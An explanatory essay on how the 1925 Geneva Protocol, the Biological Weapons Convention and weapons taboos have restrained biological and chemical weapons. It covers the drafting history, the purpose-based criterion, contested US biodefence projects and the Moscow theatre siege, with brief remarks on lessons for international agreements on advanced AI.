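# How norms and treaties have restrained the misuse of biotechnology, and what this implies for advanced AI

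## Biological weapons and the treaties that ban them

Biological weapons spread disease or poison among people, animals or crops. Two treaties ban them. States that join the Geneva Protocol of 1925 promise one another not to use chemical or biological weapons in war. States that join the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 promise not to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. Neither treaty has inspectors to check compliance, but biological weapons have stayed rare. Some researchers who want to limit the dangers of advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) study that record as a precedent.

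### What counts as a biological weapon

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin that someone holds or uses for hostile purposes, together with the means to deliver it. The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) for states that have not yet joined the convention, lists bacteria, viruses and fungi among these organisms. The possible uses it lists include not only warfare but also political assassination and infecting livestock and crops to cause hunger or economic loss.

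A toxin is a poison made by a living thing, or a synthetic copy of such a poison. Toxins fall between biological and chemical weapons because they come from organisms but, like chemical weapons, do not multiply in the victim or spread from person to person.

The definition includes purpose because the objects involved often have peaceful uses too. A vaccine plant, for example, needs fermenters, the steel tanks in which manufacturers grow microbes at a controlled temperature. A weapons plant could use the same model from the same supplier, and a visitor who saw only the tank could not tell which kind of plant it was in. Knowledge, materials and equipment that serve both peaceful and hostile purposes are called dual-use. Most weapons raise this problem less sharply, because items such as artillery shells have few peaceful uses. The parties to the BWC have tried to ease the problem by telling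 one another about facilities and activities that might arouse suspicion. According to UNODA, they are supposed to exchange forms each year on their high-security laboratories, defensive research and vaccine production facilities. These exchanges, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, are meant to reduce suspicion without inspections.

### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

Diplomats first faced the problem of dual use with poison gas, after the First World War. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, traces the debate through the committees of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. In 1920 the French delegate René Viviani argued that preventing the use of poison gas required preventing its manufacture, and that this would be harder for gas than for guns. A commission of military officers argued that limiting peacetime production would not stop use in war,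 and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's founders, wanted scientists to publish all their research on war gases because he thought a weapon every state understood would be of little use to any of them. According to Zanders, delegates hesitated to tighten the laws of war partly because many toxic chemicals had commercial value.

Public opinion still kept governments working on the subject. A conference in Washington produced a treaty against gas warfare in 1922, but it never entered into force because France objected to its submarine provisions and refused to ratify it. Three years later, governments met in Geneva to regulate the arms trade. France suggested a separate protocol against the use of gas in war. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research and advocacy group in Washington, Poland proposed adding bacteriological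 warfare. The first treaty ban on biological warfare was thus an addition to a treaty about gas. The delegates signed the protocol on 17 June 1925, and it entered into force on 8 February 1928.

The *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925) is barely a page long. Its parties accept the existing prohibition on gas, extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare", and agree to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders reads that last phrase as making the Protocol a contract, in which each state owes its promise only to the other parties, and only for as long as they keep theirs. On this reading, a state attacked with gas or germs may retaliate in kind, and states that never joined, colonies and insurgent groups have no claim to protection.

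Many governments made this explicit when they joined by attaching reservations, which are formal statements that limit what a state accepts under a treaty. Under the usual wording, the Protocol would bind the state only towards other parties, and would cease to bind it towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the rules. France attached such a reservation when it ratified in 1926. In a war between coalitions, a violation by one member could therefore release the other side from its duty towards all of them. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* concludes that the reservations and the contractual wording together turned the Protocol into a no-first-use agreement.

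The Protocol still allowed states to research, test, produce and stockpile biological weapons. A state that had reserved the right to retaliate could justify this work as preparation for doing so. But a stockpile for retaliation looks exactly like a stockpile for attack, so a neighbour who sees one has a motive to build its own. The Protocol also does not cover civil wars, as NTI points out, and has no means of checking compliance.

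The Protocol has nonetheless overcome some of these limits. Zanders reports that it had 146 parties in April 2025, and that most countries and legal scholars now regard the ban on use as customary international law, meaning rules that bind every state, whatever treaties it has ratified, because states generally follow them as law. In 1987, the Protocol also gave the UN Secretary-General a legal basis for investigating alleged uses of chemical or biological weapons. Most of the states with reservations have since withdrawn them, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly's *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024) called on the few that have not to do the same.

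### The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972

The BWC banned the possession of biological weapons, which the Protocol had not. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, becoming the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. UNODA's web page *Biological Weapons Convention* summarises the main provisions of its 15 articles.

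| Article | Subject | What the parties undertake or may do |
|---|---|---|
| I | The ban | Never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons |
| II | Destruction | To destroy existing weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes, within nine months of the treaty's entry into force |
| III | No transfer | Not to pass such weapons to anyone, or help or encourage anyone to acquire them |
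| IV | National laws | To take whatever measures are necessary to prohibit and prevent these activities on their own territory |
| V | Consultation | To consult one another and cooperate in solving problems that arise under the treaty |
| VI | Complaint | To ask the UN Security Council to investigate a suspected breach, and to cooperate with any investigation it opens |
| VII | Assistance | To help a party that a violation has exposed to danger, if the Security Council finds that this has happened |
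| X | Peaceful cooperation | To exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes as fully as possible |
| XII | Review | To meet in Geneva and review how the treaty is working, in practice about every five years |
| XIII | Duration and withdrawal | To keep the treaty without time limit, with a right to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised a country's supreme interests |

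The words "never in any circumstances" in Article I of the BWC mark the sharpest break with the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Zanders explains that each state commits itself separately under the BWC, so a violation by one party does not release the others. A state that has suffered a biological attack may not respond with one, or keep a stock for that purpose. The old reservations to the Protocol therefore became an embarrassment, because a government could hardly claim a right to retaliate with weapons it had promised never to possess.

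Article I does not name use among the acts it forbids, but the convention "effectively" prohibits it, in UNODA's word, because nobody can use a weapon without first having it. The explicit ban on use remains in the Geneva Protocol, which the BWC supplements and leaves in force. Article I bans agents by the purpose for which a state holds them, not by a list of forbidden germs, so vaccine makers and hospitals can go on working with dangerous organisms.

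The BWC binds governments, not terrorist groups or rogue laboratories, so Article IV obliges each state to make and enforce rules at home, although it leaves the content of those rules to the state. Article X concerns access to the equipment and science that biology offers for medicine and farming. Many countries expected this access in return for giving up a weapon they had no plans to build. The aims of the two articles conflict whenever an exporter refuses to sell dual-use equipment because it distrusts the buyer.

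Under Article VI of the BWC, states can lodge complaints with the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. All five are parties to the convention, and each has a strong incentive to block an investigation of itself or a close ally.

### Members and machinery

Membership of the Biological Weapons Convention is close to universal, with 189 parties in 2026 by UNODA's count. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Cost can hardly be what keeps them from joining. UNODA estimates that the contribution would be 64 dollars for Chad, 21 dollars each for Djibouti, Eritrea and Somalia, and 11,922 dollars for Israel, the largest sum among the eight.

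The sums are small because the parties have set up so little that needs funding. No international organisation implements the BWC. The treaty has an Implementation Support Unit, which the parties created in 2006 and is based in UNODA's Geneva office. In 2022 they agreed to enlarge it from three staff members to four, according to the unit's background paper, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological … Weapons* (2025). The unit organises meetings, collects the annual declarations and encourages more states to join the treaty, but it has no mandate to judge whether the parties are complying with it.

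The parties make decisions by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. In December 2025, for example, delegations from 119 parties came to Geneva for a yearly meeting scheduled to last three days. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), they could not agree on a programme of work or on the rules of procedure, and they held their final session on the opening day.

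The ban on chemical weapons is verified much more strictly than the ban on biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and its parties maintain an organisation in The Hague that sends inspectors to check compliance. The convention has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026).

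### Treaties, norms and the questions they raise

Japan, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programmes of the twentieth century, and Canada, France, Iraq and South Africa ran smaller ones. These states' behaviour did not always match their treaty commitments. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969 but ratified the two treaties only in 1975. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the BWC, joined it at the start, and then expanded its programme in secret.

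A treaty binds the states that have joined it, while a norm is a shared standard of how certain kinds of actors ought to behave and can influence even a government that has signed nothing. Treaties and norms also support each other. The 1925 Geneva Protocol justified its ban on gas by citing its condemnation by "the general opinion of the civilized world", which its drafters took to be an existing norm. The protocol extended the ban to bacteriological warfare without citing any such opinion, so there the treaty may have helped to create the norm.

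People who follow the BWC closely tend to see the norm against biological weapons as stronger than the institutions that support it. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that the treaties' anniversaries in 2025 reaffirmed both the strength of the norm and the difficulty of turning it into working institutions. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, acknowledges in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the convention lacks an institutional structure and formal verification. But he adds that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared, and he gives the BWC a major part of the credit.

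It is debatable whether the treaty deserves that credit. Most states may have avoided biological weapons because they thought them disgraceful or feared the consequences of being caught. But generals may also have found the weapons unreliable, or governments may have felt that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, in which case states would have held back even without the treaty. So what restrained the states that held back? And under what conditions did restraint last, given that the Soviet programme grew under the same treaty and norm?

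*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the BWC alongside nuclear, naval and environmental agreements, then considers a case in which the signatories of an AI treaty have no technical means of halting one another's projects. Their main reason to comply would be the damage that a violation would do to their reputation. The BWC has relied on much the same incentive for half a century, so its record is some of the best evidence of how well concern for reputation secures compliance. Whether that evidence applies to AI depends on how closely a dual-use technology that companies sell to the public resembles a weapon that most armies never wanted.

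## Banning purposes instead of materials

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans agents according to the purpose for which a state holds them, a rule that lawyers and diplomats call the general purpose criterion. This rule has kept the treaty from going out of date, but it makes violations hard to prove, because a state's purpose is harder to observe than the agents it holds.

### The wording of Article I

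Article I of the BWC bans a state from holding any biological agent or toxin if its type or amount has "no justification" for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The article names no organism, so a state may keep even a very dangerous one if it has a peaceful reason for keeping that kind in that amount.

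Goldblat (1997) reports in *The Biological Weapons Convention* how the negotiators understood the purposes the treaty permits. "Prophylactic" covers medical work such as diagnosis, treatment and immunisation. "Protective" covers masks, filters, detectors and decontamination equipment, but does not allow a state to keep germs for deterrence or retaliation. The phrase "other peaceful purposes" has remained unclear, though Goldblat assumes it includes scientific experiments.

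A state has to justify both the type and the quantity of any biological agent it holds. A hospital may need a sample of plague bacteria to identify infections, but it could not justify holding a tonne. Good intentions are not enough, since a defence ministry that sincerely fears an attack can still hold more than it needs for defence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (2009) describes a dispute over this. Some people argue that almost any activity complies with the treaty if its intent is defensive, while others think this reading undermines the treaty and could help biological weapons spread. The treaty's phrase "no justification" supports the stricter view, because it makes a stock's legality depend on whether the state can justify it, not only on how the state intends to use it.

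### Lists and purposes

A treaty could instead ban a list of agents. Lists are easy to apply because a customs officer can compare a shipment with one, and a laboratory test can settle most disputes. But a list permits whatever its drafters left off. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, screen orders against lists of regulated agents and toxins. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* calls such lists unsuitable for detecting novel or engineered sequences.

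The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) combines the two approaches. Under the definitions published by the OPCW, which carries out the treaty's inspections, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. The treaty also has schedules, which list chemicals for the inspectors to check, but the ban covers unlisted chemicals too. Chlorine, which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water, is on none of the schedules, yet a state that fills a bomb with it has made a chemical weapon.

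In practice, officials may focus on the listed chemicals and neglect the rest. In *Statement of Mr Alexander Ghionis*, Ghionis (2020) addressed the CWC's parties on behalf of the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group. He said that the time for declarations alone had passed and urged them to implement the general purpose criterion.

### The argument for a purpose test

The case for the criterion rests on four premises:

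1. The same organisms, equipment and knowledge serve peaceful and hostile ends.
2. A list of forbidden items goes out of date as science advances.
3. Purpose separates the activities that a treaty should permit from those it should forbid.
4. Outsiders can infer a state's purpose from the types and quantities it holds, from its secrecy and from the context.

If all four are true, a treaty should ban agents by purpose.

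There is good evidence that the same materials and methods serve both hostile and peaceful purposes. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, Leitenberg traces one laboratory technique through the Soviet weapons programme, the defensive programmes of Russia, Britain and the United States, and civilian medical research. The overlap is much smaller for munitions, since a bomb that spreads bacteria has hardly any peaceful use.

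Lists go out of date, although states can revise them. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (Giordano, 2025) proposes an annex to the BWC on new technologies that the parties would update on a regular schedule. They probably could not keep it current. According to Goldblat, an amendment to the BWC binds only the states that accept it, so different parties could end up with different lists. If the parties revised the list by consensus instead, any one of them could block a change.

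Purpose works well enough as a test for telling a vaccine plant from a weapons plant. It is less useful when a defender has to do some of what an attacker would do, or when states know what an activity is for but disagree about whether that purpose is peaceful.

The weakest premise of a purpose-based ban is that outsiders can infer purpose. Even quantity, which seems the most objective sign, is hard to interpret. Goldblat points out that states have never agreed how much of an agent each peaceful purpose requires, and that the treaty does not oblige them to declare what they hold. Large stocks can also serve peaceful purposes. Enemark notes in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that making vaccine for thousands of people usually requires growing the pathogen in bulk.

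Secrecy is an unreliable sign of hostile purpose too. Companies protect commercial secrets, and defence ministries hide their countries' vulnerabilities. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, adds that the United States tightened laboratory security after the September 2001 attacks to stop thefts of dangerous germs, which made its defensive research harder for outsiders to see.

Observers are then left to judge a project by its context. In 1970 Leitenberg studied whether observers could tell offensive from defensive research, and concluded that perhaps they could. But their judgement of a single project depended largely on what they already knew or suspected about the national programme behind it. Leitenberg admits that this is circular, because observers also judge the programme by its projects.

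Such suspicions can be mistaken, as a German case shows. In 2001 a campaign group called the Sunshine Project accused the German army's medical laboratories of crossing into offensive work, partly because the laboratories held a strain of bacteria with genes for antibiotic resistance. The strain already carried these genes when it arrived from a Swedish laboratory. Researchers commonly use such genes as markers in experiments, and nobody had set out to make a drug-resistant germ. The group later accepted that the army had no aggressive intention.

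David Huxsoll, a former head of the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, made the best case for inferring purpose. He told Congress in 1989 that offensive and defensive programmes use similar techniques in basic research but diverge sharply afterwards. Vaccine developers weaken a microbe and seek approval from drug regulators, while weapon makers try to make it more harmful and need enormous amounts of it. On this account, a programme's purpose becomes easier for outsiders to judge as it gets closer to producing weapons. But American defensive programmes later took up some of the work that Huxsoll had counted as prohibited.

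### Defensive research that resembles offensive research

The BWC does not mention research. A British draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing biological weapons, but according to Leitenberg the American and Soviet diplomats who drafted the final text left the word out. The omission suited American policy. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969, the memorandum implementing his decision still allowed research into their offensive aspects where defence required it. A second White House memorandum, in December 1975, listed the defensive activities that the BWC permitted. Tucker points out that it authorised studies of the country's vulnerabilities but did not authorise creating new pathogens or weapon techniques to assess a threat.

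The limits of that policy became a public issue on 4 September 2001, when *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed three secret projects.

The first, Clear Vision, began in 1997. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) feared that a Soviet-designed bomblet, a small bomb for releasing germs, was for sale on the international market. It failed to obtain one, so it built a replica without a fuse and had a contractor test how it dispersed harmless substitutes for germs. The CIA's lawyers considered this lawful because the intent was defensive, and a review led by a White House lawyer reached the same conclusion. A State Department official later objected that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it.

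Enemark finds support for the objection in the wording of Article I, which makes an exception for peaceful purposes in its paragraph on agents but not in its paragraph on weapons and delivery systems. The latter also uses the word "designed", which in Enemark's view refers to an object's features and not to its user's intentions. A rifle used to stir paint was still designed to fire bullets. Goldblat reports that when Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the treaty covered, the United States objected. It said the ban applied to items whose design showed that they could have only the forbidden use, or that their makers intended them to be capable of it. A replica of a germ bomb comes close to meeting that description, which is awkward for Washington.

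The defenders of Clear Vision could argue that a device without a fuse is not a weapon. The treaty does not specify how complete a weapon must be, and negotiators who later tried to define the term could not agree. A draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which was negotiating an addition to the treaty, included "loaded with" as an alternative to "designed to use". Under the "loaded with" wording, an unfilled replica would probably have been lawful.

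Both sides could cite James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC. In 2001 he told Miller and colleagues that the secret research they described was "foolish, but not illegal". But Enemark cites him for the view that the treaty's drafters never meant to let states build delivery devices for defence, since a state could then assemble every component of a weapon and call the work defensive.

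In the second project, Bacchus, the Defense Department built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see whether a terrorist could do the same unnoticed. The factory produced only harmless substitutes. Enemark considers the project's legality questionable because the equipment could have made a weapon with a different microbe. That argument seems weaker than the one against Clear Vision, because Bacchus deliberately used ordinary equipment that manufacturers had not designed for hostile use.

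The third project, Jefferson, was a plan to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax bacteria that Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997, and to test the American vaccine against it. At a press briefing printed in International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2001), the Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said that the United States had not yet made the strain and that the legal reviews so far had found the work lawful. Clarke said the treaty allowed "small, limited quantities" of a known agent for defensive study. That phrase is not in Article I, but a small amount for testing a vaccine is easy to justify under the article's actual wording. Enemark also thinks the more favourable reading is probably fairer here, because the strain already existed in Russia. But Leitenberg reports that the army's own biodefence laboratory had earlier declined to repeat the Russian work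 for fear of breaching the treaty. The Pentagon approved the project in October 2001.

Secrecy weakened the American case more than any single experiment did. The United States had not mentioned the projects in its annual declarations to the other BWC parties. Tucker argues that Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had carried out the same work in secret. In Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, a European official predicted that other states would find it easier to pass off their own work as defence. Few governments complained in public, however, and the attacks of 11 September soon drew attention elsewhere.

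### Incapacitating agents and the Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. On the fourth day Russian forces pumped an aerosol anaesthetic into the building and then stormed it. The drug, which was related to fentanyl, an opioid that hospitals use in surgery, disabled both militants and hostages. About 130 hostages died, most from the drug's effects.

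The CWC's definition of a toxic chemical includes chemicals that cause temporary incapacitation, so whether the operation was legal depended on its purpose. The treaty permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". It defines riot control agents as unlisted chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure. The treaty text reproduced by NTI bans their use as a method of warfare.

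In Russia's favour, freeing hostages in one's own capital looks like law enforcement, and the word "including" suggests that police may use chemicals other than riot control agents. But the type and quantity must suit the purpose, and a dose that kills more than a tenth of the hostages hardly suits a rescue. A broad exemption would also let armies develop and stockpile incapacitating weapons by labelling them police equipment.

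Everyone knew that Russia's purpose was to end a siege. States disagreed about whether that purpose justified the means, which no inspection could have settled. In 2021 the CWC's parties voted, with Russia opposed, to treat the use of aerosolized drugs that act on the central nervous system as inconsistent with the treaty's law-enforcement exemption. The BWC has no such exemption, so a government that wanted to use an incapacitating toxin in the same way would have to argue that this was an "other peaceful purpose".

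### Organisms designed with new methods

Genetic engineering did not exist when diplomats wrote the BWC, yet the treaty covers its products without amendment. Article I applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it will also cover future organisms designed on a computer. Goldblat explains that the same wording covers toxins made by chemical synthesis as well as those taken from living things. The United States had already renounced toxin weapons in 1970.

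An organism that the BWC covers may still be lawful, depending on its purpose. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* describes Insect Allies, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It planned to use insects to spread engineered viruses among crops, giving the plants traits that would protect them from disease. Others could plausibly use the same technology to do harm. The engineered viruses would not be on any list of known pathogens, but the BWC covers them immediately. The programme is lawful if the viruses are meant to protect crops, but not if they are meant to destroy an enemy's harvest.

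The question is harder when scientists make a germ more dangerous in order to study a threat that may not exist. Enemark describes US government-sponsored work that altered cowpox, a virus that can infect people, to learn how easily someone might make smallpox more lethal. He argues that creating such new agents should count as a violation unless the state can justify it, and quotes Susan Wright's view that without evidence of a threat there is no reasonable justification. Gerald Parker, an American official, proposed a similar limit in an interview that Tucker quotes. He said that a new federal biodefence centre would not make germs more harmful merely to explore what might happen, but might do so if validated information indicated that somebody else already had. This test makes it clearer what counts as a justification, but other governments cannot check the information if it is secret.

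### Proving a violation

Giordano argues that because the criterion is so broad, modern disputes about compliance become arguments over interpretation. An accuser who finds a suspicious organism must show that it has no peaceful justification, and the accused state holds most of the evidence. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of violating the BWC and convened a formal meeting of the parties. According to Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022), the parties reached no consensus on whether the allegations had merit.

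Governments that cannot judge one another's intentions tend to prepare for what a rival could do. Tucker calls the result a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive research alarms others and they expand their own programmes in response. A purpose-based rule for AI could face the same problem.

Governments can make the purpose of their research easier to prove by recording and reviewing it before anyone challenges it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation compared how five governments were doing this in 2008. The US Department of Homeland Security generally required approval before a project began, while Pentagon projects went ahead unless someone stopped them. British defence scientists consulted treaty advisers informally when they saw a need. In Canada, three experts from outside the government audited the whole defensive programme each year, including its classified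 projects, and published a report on the unclassified part. The German army did no classified biodefence research and posted the goals and content of its medical projects on its website, where foreign governments could read them.

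## What a weapons taboo is and how to tell whether it restrains

Leaders may reject biological weapons because they consider them shameful, fear retaliation in kind, or think the weapons are hardly worth having. These motives look the same from outside because in each case the weapons go unused.

### Norms, stigma and taboos

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Others therefore see breaking a norm as wrong, not just unusual. Because a norm applies to actors with a given identity, a rule that civilised states do not use gas can restrain only governments that want to count as civilised.

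Stigma is the disgrace attached to a weapon and to those who own or use it. Observers recognise from such disapproval that somebody has broken a norm, and governments that expect it explain themselves in advance. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which would not have needed to justify keeping land mines in South Korea if no norm against mines had been emerging.

Following the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (Blair, Chu and Schwartz, 2022) reserves the word "taboo" for norms so deeply held that people do not even consider breaking them. *Americans Don't Think that Using Nuclear Weapons is a Taboo* (Washington Monthly, 2011) adds that, under a taboo, people's belief that the act is wrong changes little when the expected costs and benefits change. A general with a taboo against gas would reject it even if it would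 win the battle, not just because the wind is unreliable.

This definition makes a strong taboo hard for historians to identify. A fully accepted norm isn't discussed, because nobody proposes to break it. But nobody discusses a useless weapon either, so an archive with no mention of germ warfare could indicate a very strong taboo or none at all.

### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, campaigners try to persuade governments that something they take for granted is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigned for armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral. Campaigners like him need an organisation to work from, which for Dunant was the future Red Cross. They also have to overcome existing ideas, such as the view among commanders of the time that captured medics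 were spoils of war.

Once enough states have adopted the norm, a cascade begins, and governments join even without pressure from their own citizens. Finnemore and Sikkink find that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, though they admit nobody has explained why. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines in May 1997, and by December more than 120 did. It also matters which states join. The support of France and Britain, which both made mines, probably counted for more than that of countries that had none to give up. Governments that join at this stage want other states to accept them, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. Approval abroad also helps a government at home, because citizens compare it with other governments.

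The last stage is internalisation, when people stop arguing about the norm and follow it almost automatically. Professional training helps, since doctors and soldiers learn what their colleagues consider proper along with technical skills. Many norms never get this far. For example, some of the women who won the vote also campaigned against alcohol, but that campaign never reached a tipping point.

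The norm against biological weapons is hard to place in this scheme. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest a treaty's entry into force as a rough sign that a norm has reached critical mass, but the BWC needed only 22 ratifications to take effect, far fewer than a third of the world's states. Nearly all states have since joined, which looks like a completed cascade. Yet the secret Soviet programme shows that a government can join without internalising the norm.

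### Whether the aversion is ancient or made

Hostility to poison is old. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites the Laws of Manu, an ancient Indian code that forbade leaders to fight with poisoned arrows. Some scholars think the feeling is part of human nature. Michelle Bentley, a contributor to Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues' *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, thinks policymakers have neglected the real repulsion that biological weapons arouse and should build it into the rules. Michael Mandelbaum went further and traced opposition to gas to an inherited aversion.

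In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald (1996) find the genetic explanation implausible. Richard Price instead offers a genealogy, a history of how people came, partly by accident, to treat one weapon as different from all others. In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had made such a weapon. The delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Germany used chlorine in 1915 anyway, and defended it as no crueller than tearing soldiers apart with artillery.

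After the First World War, the chemical industry exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs, and the armies' gas departments did the same to survive budget cuts. Opponents of gas spread the same frightening stories, and the public demanded a ban. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute prohibition. Delegates accepted it as a restatement of older rules, and it later became the basis of the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas. Each ban thus drew its authority from an earlier one that few people had taken seriously.

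Price also looks at which arguments became impossible to make. In the 1920s, Senator David Reed told the US Senate that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. When Iraq used gas in the 1980s, its government said it accepted the general rule against gas and pleaded self-defence, but did not claim that gas was humane.

The two accounts are easier to combine than their proponents suggest. A constant human disgust cannot explain why opinion changed so much between 1915 and the 1980s, or why gas caused more outrage than fire-bombing. But disgust may have made gas easier to condemn, and according to Finnemore and Sikkink, Price himself thinks the association with poison helped the ban survive. Campaigners have to draw such connections for an audience, and some old prohibitions lapsed because nobody defended them. A church council condemned the crossbow in 1139 for the barbarous wounds it caused,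 but Europeans kept using it. Germ weapons, a late addition to the Geneva Protocol, have less of a history of such campaigning than gas.

### Other reasons for restraint

Deterrence means dissuading an enemy from an act by threatening harm the enemy will not accept. If deterrence alone explained why states don't use banned weapons, they would use them against opponents who could not retaliate. Price and Tannenwald list wars in which states did not use gas against such opponents, including those in Spain, Korea, Algeria and Vietnam. Including Vietnam is somewhat generous, since American forces used large amounts of tear gas and herbicides there, but they did not use lethal gas, which would also have been available.

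The case for disutility, the view that the weapon is not worth having, is stronger for germs than for gas because disease acts slowly and may spread to the attacker's own side. Two other contributors to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, argue that pathogens able to cause a pandemic are useless for attack or deterrence because nobody could control them. Horowitz and Narang, whom Allison and colleagues cite, found that states seeking a deterrent lost much of their interest in chemical and biological weapons once they had nuclear ones. Still, by the most thorough unclassified count, 23 states have had, or probably had, a biological weapons programme since 1915, so their governments evidently saw some use in it, at least for a time.

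Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, proposed military culture as a rival explanation in the 1990s. He compared three practices that governments had tried to restrict before the Second World War: gas warfare, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Only the restriction on gas held, although the submarine rules were explicit too. Legro concluded that each armed service's settled ideas about how to fight predicted its behaviour better than the strength of the rule did. Armies that prized rapid movement disliked gas because it slowed their own troops, while the German submarine service had built itself around sinking merchant ships.

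These explanations lead to different expectations about what historians should find.

| Explanation | Why the state holds back | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Leaders regard use as out of the question | They leave the option unexamined even when it would help them | They weigh it like any other option |
| Deterrence | Leaders fear the enemy's reply | Restraint ends when the enemy cannot reply | They spare enemies who cannot reply |
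| Disutility | Commanders expect little from the weapon | Trials disappoint and armies stop buying it | Commanders expect it to work, yet do not use it |
| Military culture | The weapon does not suit the way a service fights | Officers neglect it but break other rules | Officers prepare to use it and civilians stop them |

Price and Tannenwald would object that this comparison is too neat. They argue that armies were unprepared for gas warfare in 1939 partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. They also argue that fear of retaliation needs explaining, since the same governments feared bombing but bombed each other anyway. These are reasonable points, but if every rival explanation is treated as an effect of the taboo, no evidence could count against the claim that the taboo restrained governments. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking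 the records for evidence that the taboo shaped military decisions, for instance whether officers between the wars neglected gas because politicians discouraged it or because they had never liked it.

Violators' attempts to hide or deny what they did are another kind of evidence. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the chemical attacks in Syria were reinforcing the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and other governments reacted with outrage. He told BackStory, for *Rules of Engagement*, that earlier users of gas had similarly confirmed that such weapons were abnormal by refusing to admit using them. Denial shows that a norm exists and that the violator expects to suffer for breaking it, but not that the norm restrains, since the violator has already broken it.

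### Evidence from nuclear decisions

Tannenwald's work on nuclear weapons comes closest to applying the test to actual decisions. For roughly ten years after 1945, the United States had little to fear from nuclear retaliation, so deterrence explains little of why it did not use the bomb in the crises over Berlin, Korea and Taiwan's offshore islands. Price and Tannenwald concede that causes other than the taboo, such as a shortage of bombs and doubts about their effect, played a part.

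In discussions in spring 1953, President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wanted to treat small nuclear weapons as ordinary arms and considered using them to end the Korean War. They were most troubled by public hostility to the idea, so they had to take into account a taboo they did not hold themselves. By the Gulf War of 1991, a senior official could reportedly dismiss the nuclear option by saying, "We just don't do things like that."

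That sounds much more like a taboo, though it was also easy to keep, because American forces could do comparable damage in Iraq with conventional weapons and the survival of the United States was never at stake. Price and Tannenwald answer that the United States had developed those alternatives partly because nuclear weapons were politically unusable. They also note a less welcome effect. The bombing of Iraq's power and water systems led to vast numbers of civilian deaths from disease and lack of clean water, yet it attracted less horror than a small nuclear weapon would have.

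### Gas in the Second World War

In the Second World War, both sides in Europe had stocks of poison gas and expected the other to use it, but neither used it on the battlefield. According to Price and Tannenwald, historians largely agree on three causes: warnings of retaliation, revulsion backed by public opinion and the Geneva Protocol, and armies that were not ready to fight with gas. Historians disagree about how much each cause mattered.

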